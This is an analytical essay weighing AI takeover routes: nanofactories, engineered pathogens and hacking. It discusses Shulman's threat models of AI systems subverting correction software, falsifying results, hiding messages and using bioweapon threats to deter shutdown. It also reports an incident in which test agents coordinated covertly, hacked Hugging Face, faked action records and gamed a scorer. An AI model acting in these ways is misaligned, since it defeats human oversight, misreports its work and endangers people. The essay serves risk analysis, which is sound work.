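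Finding the best fold for a protein chain is extremely hard in general, but AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of real proteins by learning from patterns in known ones, without solving the general problem or simulating the folding process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that experimental methods, at their current rate, would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year.

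AlphaFold showed that a problem can be intractable in its general form and still have a shortcut for the cases that matter. The seventh-power rule therefore doesn't prove that an AI could never predict how nanomachines behave. A model trained on accurate calculations for small systems might also work for larger ones.

But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories around the world had spent half a century measuring. In the formula, its b was very low because other people had already done the experiments. Nobody has a comparable collection of measurements for stiff molecular machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AlphaFold mainly outputs final shapes. It does not fully predict what a protein does or explain why it folds as it does, and experiments still give finer detail about the other molecules attached to it. An AI designing a factory would need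 to know how its parts move, stick and fail.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best measurements of research acceleration come from AI companies studying their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had little room left to improve on the test fifteen months later.

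The gain in research speed within Anthropic has been harder to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once the company's model Claude was producing most of the code, people could not review it fast enough, which Anthropic described as a case of Amdahl's law. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. That figure came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, people still supervised the work, and the company did not claim a sustained doubling of its research pace.

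Claude does 26 percent of the work, but that part may be easier than the rest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that picks the low apples. The robot may fill many baskets while people still spend most of the day on ladders. Even if Claude's 26 percent had once taken 26 percent of everybody's time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. It could be faster than that if Claude also helps people with the other 74 percent, but the 26 percent figure doesn't measure that help.

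METR tried a more direct test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and a further gain of one percent took a person roughly 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models the already optimised record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 of computing each, but they made only small contributions. Newer models may do better, but the contest takes place entirely on computers and gives a clear score, so it is close to the easiest kind of research to automate.

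Progress could speed up sharply if AI systems improve their successors enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, two of them at METR, defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. AI has long helped to build better AI, so feedback alone doesn't meet this definition. The paper also warns against assuming that full automation of AI research would be enough. Each of its models gives a condition that depends on elasticities, meaning how much one quantity changes when another rises by one percent. In METR's note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the nine economists describe the purpose as forecasting how capable AI will become.

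If the condition holds and AI systems become vastly better within a year, s in the formula would rise, perhaps enormously, but e would rise only indirectly. An experiment in AI research is a computing job that an AI can start, stop and copy, and the result comes back as data. In chemistry, somebody has to prepare a surface, pump the air out of a chamber and repair the instrument when it breaks. Better AI could also speed up chemistry by designing better instruments and simulations, but people or robots would have to build the instruments first.

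### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably speed up research as a whole. They expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years, beginning soon after AI systems can collectively match human researchers.

Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so a hundred times as much effort in a year yields only about 30 times as much progress. On these assumptions, total research effort must grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario it grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than three centuries of progress.

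They then account for the laboratory work that research requires. About 70 percent of spending on research and development goes on labour, so they model the pace of research as (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75, where C is cognitive labour and P is physical labour and equipment. With P held fixed, and ignoring the increasing difficulty of discovery, making research 30 times as fast takes about 650 times as much cognitive labour. The AI growth they expect would supply many times that amount.

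By contrast, if 30 percent of titotal's 60 years is laboratory work, the earlier formula implies that more thinking can't bring the programme below 18 years unless the laboratory speeds up. The results differ because MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula always lets more thought make up for missing equipment, while the earlier one does so only through a higher e. Their assumption is reasonable for research as a whole, because researchers who run short of equipment can turn to problems that need less of it. They say a century's worth of progress could happen with none in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. But an AI that needs a particular weapon can't switch to other problems. The 70 percent also includes the wages of people who do manual work in laboratories, so the share that thought alone could replace is smaller.

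MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise part of this problem. They expect slower gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and in a footnote they consider what happens if researchers run out of useful parallel tasks and must wait for experiments that have to be done one after another. They write that the case for a century of progress in a decade then no longer seems clear. Chemistry at the scale of single atoms might well be such a field, at least at first, since nobody can test the second stage of a machine before the first stage works.

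An estimate for nanotechnology would be more useful than an average for all research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has tried to make one. It suggests choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they can use, and then estimating how long they would take. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level systems could not, the estimate would at least identify the ability on which the argument depends. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such an analysis, which was about solar power.

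### Slow staff or a laboratory that must first be built

An AI could raise e in two ways, and titotal sees a problem with each. It could use human laboratory staff, but they work at human speed and so wouldn't finish within a few years. It could replace them with an automated laboratory, but humans would have to build that, which titotal thinks would probably also take more than a few years. The formula leaves out construction time, but an AI with a two-year deadline would have no time left for experiments if the laboratory took two years to build.

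Some automated laboratories are already fast. In 2025 a team at North Carolina State University described one that makes tiny semiconductor crystals called quantum dots. Earlier versions waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one keeps the chemicals flowing and takes a reading every half second, and it collected at least ten times as much data. The formula requires this kind of improvement, but the laboratory demonstrated it in only one narrow type of experiment.

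In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots to run. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and the AI was improving a process that already worked, on equipment Ginkgo already owned.

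Fast experiments are no use if their results are misinterpreted. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data the following year and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the system had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known.

Placing atoms mechanically is further from automation than any of these, since the 2026 carbon experiments took place a few degrees above absolute zero. Machine learning could shorten some of the worst delays. Moriarty, whose team gave up on diamond, has suggested using it to restore microscope tips, sort images and position atoms. titotal expects this to speed up parts of the work, but still expects human-scale delays in preparing samples and working out what went wrong.

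The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo challenged all of this in a reply under the post. He asked whether a million superintelligences, rather than humans, could do it in a few years. He guessed about 50 percent for some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only about 5 percent for one made of diamondoid. He thought they would have plenty of clever ideas but would be short of either experimental data or computing power. He was uncertain by many orders of magnitude about how much of each the work needs, and he thought a million superintelligences could supply several orders of magnitude more than humanity has so far. He admitted that he had made the number up, and said that titotal's numbers seemed no better founded.

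Kokotajlo also distrusted forecasts based on today's pace. Someone using that method in 1600 would have put flying machines thousands of years away. World output took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now, a thirtyfold acceleration. Research would need the same speed-up to produce the weapon, but the acceleration in output took four centuries. titotal replied that "at least 100 years" would have been a correct forecast in 1600, and that for every invention that changed the world, many others proved impractical.

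Kokotajlo argued that human staff would not slow the AI systems to a human pace, because people would do only the physical work while the AI systems did the thinking. He thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or perhaps a couple of years, but no more than a few. But he was assuming a million superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them. titotal asked whether nobody in that nation would tip off the outside world, and why AI systems with that much control over people would need nanotechnology. titotal argued that nanotechnology would have to come before such control if it were the means of defeating humanity. Kokotajlo answered that he had not been assuming that order.

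His 50 percent is therefore a guess about what AI systems could build once they command a country's labour. By then they would already have much of what a takeover is meant to gain. titotal suggested modelling the route from a more modest starting point, in which an AI blackmails the dictator of a small country into setting up a research programme. Blackmail is a conventional means, and a dictator who builds secret laboratories for an AI could also give it money, computers and soldiers.

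## Engineered pathogens: between existing and invented technology

A dictator's secret laboratories could more plausibly develop a pathogen than a nanofactory, because governments have run secret biological weapons programmes before. A pathogen also avoids the largest uncertainty in the nanotechnology route, which is whether an AI could build a stiff machine that copies itself. Pathogens already copy themselves, and infected people spread them.

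This route is only partly conventional. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and European states survived it. An AI that wanted a weapon able to kill nearly everyone would have to invent it. The amount of invention required depends on the weapon's purpose.

### Shulman's argument about equipment

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman calls biological weapons the weapons of mass destruction that depend least on huge amounts of physical equipment. Nuclear weapons require uranium mines and centrifuges, which an AI can't produce by thinking alone. A contagious disease also needs less of a delivery system than anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person and for which the Soviet Union tried to design munitions.

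Shulman says the Soviet bioweapons programme employed something like 50,000 people but did not develop that much. This seems to count against his view, but he attributes the limited results to the technology of the day. He expects modern biotechnology, with AI systems at or beyond the extreme of human skill, to achieve far more.

"Not that much" is relative, since the Soviet programme's weapons could have killed a great many people. A government has little use for a disease that would also kill its own population, so the Soviet failure to make one is weak evidence that nobody could. It does show that biological weapons are not easy to perfect, even with a large staff and a state budget.

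Shulman also points to AlphaFold as evidence that AI can make major advances in biology without continuous feedback from experiments. But AlphaFold had decades of measured protein structures to learn from. How a new disease would spread and whom it would kill depend on immune systems and human behaviour as well as on molecules. Natural epidemics provide some data about this, but they are a poor guide to a disease unlike any natural one.

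### A threat that prevents shutdown

The least demanding use of a pathogen is deterrence. Governments could destroy the server farms that hostile AI systems run on. But an AI that had shown it could kill most of their citizens would be more like a nuclear power than a criminal, and Shulman asks whether governments would still destroy its servers.

Patel objected that a government should prefer the death of most of its people to losing all power to AI. Shulman replied that the choice would be less clear, because leaders would be weighing certain death now against an uncertain future in which the AI might keep its promises or humans might catch up.

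The threat can work even if the weapon couldn't kill everyone. Suppose the government of a country of 100 million people thinks there is a one in ten chance that the AI has a weapon that would kill half of them and would use it if attacked. By that estimate, bombing the servers would cause an expected five million deaths. Many leaders would hesitate, even if they thought the AI was probably bluffing.

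To get governments even that far, the AI needs a credible demonstration. Anyone can claim to have a terrible weapon, and governments might mistake a small outbreak for a natural one. Patel suggested an agent that turns everybody blue. This would prove that the AI could reach people, but not that it could kill them. It would also reveal a hostile AI to every government, which could then start work on protective equipment and treatments.

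Governments would also ask whether the AI would carry out the threat while it depended on human workers, since killing them would probably destroy it too. Shulman thinks the risk of being destroyed would restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. Developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems in training, so the systems that emerge may not care much about the survival of any one copy. They might accept mutual destruction if some copies survived with equipment that could rebuild industry, although he describes such equipment as "a very extreme technological demand". Without it the threat would be suicidal, but so are many nuclear threats, and states take those seriously. An AI would also have less to lose if it expected humans to delete it anyway.

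Shulman doesn't think such a threat is enough for a takeover. The threat would hold off countermeasures while the AI built up robots and factories. Every government able to attack the servers would have to stay deterred throughout, and each would have a strong reason to look for a way to escape the threat.

### A threat that spares those who surrender

Shulman also describes an AI that releases a deadly disease after developing a countermeasure, which it gives only to people who surrender. Seeing them survive while others die might lead individuals or whole states to submit to the AI's authority.

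This route requires inventing both a pathogen and a countermeasure, then getting the countermeasure to the people who surrender. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows that design can be a small part of that work. The company settled on the design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, and many poorer countries waited much longer for doses. An AI might skip the trials, at the risk that its countermeasure fails, but it would still need factories, transport and staff during a pandemic. It would also have to stop its opponents from copying the treatment.

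If the AI succeeded, it would gain more than it could from deterrence alone. People who relied on it for protection would have a reason to keep the power stations running, so the AI could restrain human resistance while preserving the workforce.

### Extinction and the RAND study

Extinction is much harder to cause. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer's team at the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could cause it through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. In Scientific American, Vermeer notes that a disease with a lethality of 99.99 percent would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

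His figure assumes that everyone catches the disease. If N is the world's population, a the share who catch it and f the share of those who die, the number of survivors is

S = N(1 − af).

If a disease killed everyone who caught it but one person in a hundred never caught it, 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would survive. Even if it killed 99.9999 percent of the population, about 8,000 people would be left. Beyond a certain point, making the disease deadlier hardly reduces the number of survivors, because most of them were never infected.

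Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design pathogens that were nearly 100 percent lethal and use AI to spread them rapidly around the world. They thought the main limitation was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The AI would have to find and kill these people by other means. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, the team concluded that this would require human assistance or generally capable robots. The AI would also need to be able to keep itself running after the people who maintained it were gone.

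The two accounts of the team's conclusion on pathogens differ slightly. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility". The team also warns that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so humanity could go extinct later even if the disease left enough people to recover.

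Takeover requires far fewer deaths than extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its 9 million people, or about one in 8,000.

The comparison supports the point that a conqueror needs to break resistance and can leave nearly everyone alive. But the German army had already invaded the Netherlands when German planes bombed Rotterdam. The bombing demonstrated what Germany then threatened to do to Utrecht, and Germany had soldiers who could occupy the country. An AI with a pathogen and no army might persuade governments to leave it alone, but would find it harder to make them obey.

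### Mirror life

Some biological threats would require much more invention than others. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Many of these molecules can exist in two forms, like left and right gloves. Living things use one form of the building blocks for their proteins and one form for their DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

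The immune system recognises many pathogens by the shapes of their molecules, so it might respond poorly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not control them either. The group could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. Some members had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss their warning as hostility to the research.

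One objection is that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food, because many nutrients on Earth have the wrong handedness for them. The group thought some of the bacteria might still find enough. No experiment has settled this, and the group recommended against creating the bacteria to test it.

Chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA, but making a living mirror cell would be far harder. The scientists thought the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. If it is ten years away and an AI has two years, the AI would have to speed up research by a factor of at least 5, compared with at least 30 for titotal's nanofactory, though both estimates are rough.

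Mirror life is better evidence for a self-copying threat than diamondoid bacteria are, because specialists in the relevant fields have made the case for it from known biology. Shulman mentions that Yudkowsky has begun to discuss self-copying systems made from biological material, since some people doubt that non-biological ones are possible. But mirror bacteria would be of little use to an AI that wanted obedient subjects, because the AI would have no obvious way to spare people who surrendered or the crops they ate.

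### What AI adds today

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how much AI helps people with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together approximated the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

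Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

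The trial had too few successes to show much more. Its design assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the success rate observed, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work was also easier than a real project because the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and treated the steps as separate tasks.

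One explanation for the poor results is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models could correct this even if the people following their instructions were no more skilled.

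Others doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that treat it as one may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that determination can sometimes make up for missing training, though it involved chemistry rather than virology and doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

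The trial's largest limitation as evidence about takeover is that its participants were beginners who had to decide what to ask. An AI directing its own project could plan the work and hire skilled people. The trial is therefore better evidence about the danger from an amateur with a chatbot than about the danger from an AI with money and experienced staff.

Anthropic assesses whether its models could help people make known or new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use known kinds. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is currently the main barrier. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities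 but falls short of CB-2. Elsewhere in the card, however, the company says that it is hard to be fully confident about CB-1 and that it takes the conservative view.

Anthropic's reasons for the CB-2 judgement are the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. These are serious weaknesses for a takeover plan, which would need an original weapon and leave little room for undetected mistakes.

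The margin may be small. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for the previous version, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The decision also depends on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's earlier definition focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that the company described the change to replacing world-leading specialists as a clarification. A model can give a team a lot of assistance without replacing its best scientist. MCNAIR's outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the judgement depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work, which makes them hard for outsiders to repeat.

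An AI that reached CB-2 would be near the top of the expert-level range in this field and far below superintelligence in general, which is much less than Yudkowsky's beaker scenario requires. But CB-2 covers any new weapon with catastrophic potential, and most of those would fall far short of killing nearly everyone. World-leading specialists have never made a weapon that could do that, so an AI that only matched them might not manage it either, at least without a large AI population and years of laboratory work.

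### Hiding the physical work

Someone must still produce, test and release the pathogen, however good its design. These steps require buildings, materials and staff, which give defenders several chances to notice them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine strategies against people who might use AI to develop such weapons. According to the report, the risk is potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, public health bodies and technology companies develop the right safeguards. The United States has also introduced new rules on synthetic DNA orders, according to a recent story listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

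Some of the defences are still plans. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on RAND exercises about advanced AI, lists enhanced biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that the American government could develop. Early warning would also help less against an AI that wanted governments to know about its weapon.

The usual reply to the objection about physical work is that an AI could get people to do it. In its criticism of the RAND study, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI could hire or convince people instead of waiting for capable robots.

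The Soviet biological weapons programme offers some support for this. It expanded after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military cause only in 1992. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and had a fatal accident, yet neither fully exposed it. But a police state protected it, and foreign intelligence services had suspected for years that such work was under way.

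The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a private group, is a less encouraging precedent for an AI. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, and in 1995 it used a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground instead. Better advice might have changed the result, and an AI could supply it. But the AI would still have to rely on its helpers' reports of what happened in the laboratory, and helpers skilled enough to report accurately would also be the most likely to work out what they were making.

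## Breaking into computer systems

An AI that broke into computers would not need a laboratory, or a skilled helper who might work out what the project was for. Most of its targets are already on the internet. For decades, criminals have broken into such systems for money, and governments have done so to spy on each other. Every step is therefore conventional, although nobody has ever used hacking to take over a country.

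### Why Shulman starts with computers

In his interview with Patel, Shulman argues that human control of AI would fail first in software. If an AI used a robot to shoot somebody, its developers would normally notice and train it not to, so AI systems that command armed robots against human wishes must already have put themselves beyond correction. The means of correction are all software, including the programs that adjust a model after bad behaviour, the tools researchers use to look for deception inside it, and the checks on what it does online. An AI might be able to break into the computers that run these programs, or leave weaknesses in the programs if its developers ask it to help write them.

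An AI that secretly controlled this software could also falsify the results. Patel assumed the AI would then escape onto the internet, but Shulman replied that it wouldn't need to. It could stay on its developer's servers, where people would keep paying for electricity, adding chips and training more capable successors.

A patient AI can wait while companies build robots and automated factories for profit and governments automate their armed forces for fear that their rivals will do it first. In Shulman's account, the takeover might then consist of a largely automated army disobeying an order. Patel objected that people surely wouldn't give one AI access to every robot. Shulman answered that separate controls wouldn't help if compromised AI systems had designed all of them to be vulnerable.

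Patel supported this with the example of Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. In a 1984 lecture, Thompson explained how a programmer could hide a way into a system so that nobody would find it by reading the system's code. Patel exaggerated when he said Thompson gave himself access to every Unix machine, but the lecture did show that inspecting code is not always enough.

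An AI may also have reason not to wait, because its developers might replace it with a newer model that has different aims, or discover what it has done. If it acts before people have built the robots, it needs another source of physical power, such as human allies or a biological threat.

An AI that waited for people to build a robot army would need the fewest inventions but the most secrecy, because it would probably have to hide for years. In 2020, a security firm discovered Russian government hackers who had been inside the computer systems of American government departments and companies for about nine months. If an AI's chance of discovery were 5 percent a month, it would have a 29 percent chance of staying hidden for two years. At 1 percent a month, it would have a 79 percent chance. Nobody knows the real monthly chance of discovery, but it would probably rise with the number of people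 and independent organisations the AI had to fool.

### What a break-in provides

Like biological weapons, hacking suits AI systems that own almost nothing. Shulman compares this advantage to progress in AI, where better software improves every existing chip at once, while a better chip design helps only after somebody makes the new chips. A break-in also gives the intruder the use of machines that other people have already built and paid for. Once one copy of an AI has learned how to break in, other copies can use that knowledge.

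The most obvious things an AI could gain by breaking into computer systems are information and money. Shulman suggests that an AI with access to enough private messages and devices could know where political leaders were at any given time, which would help it bargain with or threaten them. He doesn't think money would be enough, since even tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't pay for an army to match a nation's.

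Computing power is hard to steal. The largest models run on many specialised chips with very fast connections between them, and most of those chips are in big data centres. An AI therefore can't spread itself across millions of home computers and expect to think as well as before. It has to hide where the chips are, and heavy use there slows the service for paying customers and raises electricity readings. Its own developer's servers are an attractive place to hide because people already expect it to run there.

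Intruders can also take control of physical machines on a network. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that operated the substations. Staff with access to the equipment switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

Hacking alone can't provide territory or factories. Cold Takes describes the problem as finding an "AI headquarters", a place where AI systems can safely run servers, do research and make military equipment. A hacked server is a poor headquarters because its owner can switch it off after discovering the intruder. An AI can also hack only robots that already exist. Even if it took over every military drone in the world, its strength would still depend on the number of drones and on whoever refuelled them.

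A break-in can therefore protect AI systems from shutdown as long as it stays secret. But it can help them overcome human resistance only to the extent that people have already given networked machines physical power.

### How skilled AI systems are at hacking

To break into well-defended systems and stay there, the AI would have to be at least as good as the best human teams, because some of those teams would be defending against it. It would also need many copies working in parallel, since there are many systems to attack and watch. It would not need new science. Finding an unknown flaw in a program is a kind of research, but people already do it routinely, so the AI would not have to speed research up. The experiment usually consists of running the program and seeing what happens, so the laboratory delays that would slow a nanotechnology project hardly apply.

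The best public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded on 73 percent of separate expert-level hacking tasks; no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

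A month later, a newer version of the same model finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could handle the industrial equipment.

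Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six with about 26 to 88 percent, so the improvement could partly be luck. But AISI has other evidence of rapid improvement. It estimates how long tasks take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. The two newest models then exceeded that trend by so much that the test could no longer measure them properly, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

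AISI's simulated networks are small and have no active defenders. The attacker starts with access and is not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Longer attacks are also harder to complete. If each step succeeded or failed independently, a 60 percent chance of completing 32 steps would mean a little over 98 percent reliability per step, and a campaign ten times as long would succeed less than one time in a hundred. Attackers can often retry a failed step, so this estimate is too low for a network without defenders, but when defenders are present, each retry is another chance to get noticed.

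In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models it had rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework reserves this level for models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new attacks on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it based the rating on a cautious interpretation of tests rather than on real attacks. But the rating covers well-protected systems, which AISI's simulations left out.

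### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months earlier, AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, in an environment supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the other agents.

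Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes how agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave notes for each other on a service for installing software. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did roughly 95 percent of the work, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

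The agents started with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, then found and combined previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face was a working business with its own security staff, so the attack is better evidence of the agents' ability than an attack in a simulation without defenders. It is weaker evidence that they could break into a bank's or an army's systems, and exposed login details made the attack easier.

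The agents wanted to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read a record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the code in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attackers were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions online, but agrees that the agents were trying to cheat. It adds that OpenAI's scorer did not check how codes had been obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

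The incident was therefore not an attempted takeover. The investigators found no plan to gain lasting control over anything beyond the test. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack on Hugging Face died down. The agents tampered with their own records, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked actions, but these were small trials aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the findings that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

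The agents' cooperation is more worrying. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Shulman had told Patel that it would be hard to stop AI systems from communicating, and expected them to hide messages in places such as public web pages and scientific papers. OpenAI did not grasp what these agents were doing even though they hid very little.

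The agents were also clumsy. Some ignored requests to stop interfering with one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. A takeover would require far more discipline and a shared aim that outlasted each agent's task. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### How long it took to notice

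OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to the test but advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents crashed the software service by overloading it. OpenAI repaired the service, removed the access the agents had gained and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents built a new message board the next day.

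An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to the attack, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It has since isolated the research model and increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning.

The agents had not been trying hard to avoid human attention, so an AI that did try might well have lasted longer. But OpenAI's staff were not expecting an attack of this kind, and now they are. Each incident that falls short of a takeover makes the next one harder to hide, at least if people respond to it.

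### When the defenders have AI too

The main objection to this route is that defenders can use the same AI. They can also search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and AI companies can give them new models before anyone else. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. But a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it, and an attacker may need just one unrepaired machine.

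A simple calculation shows what each side's AI would change. Suppose an attacker keeps trying to get into one target. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is

p / [p + (1 − p)d].

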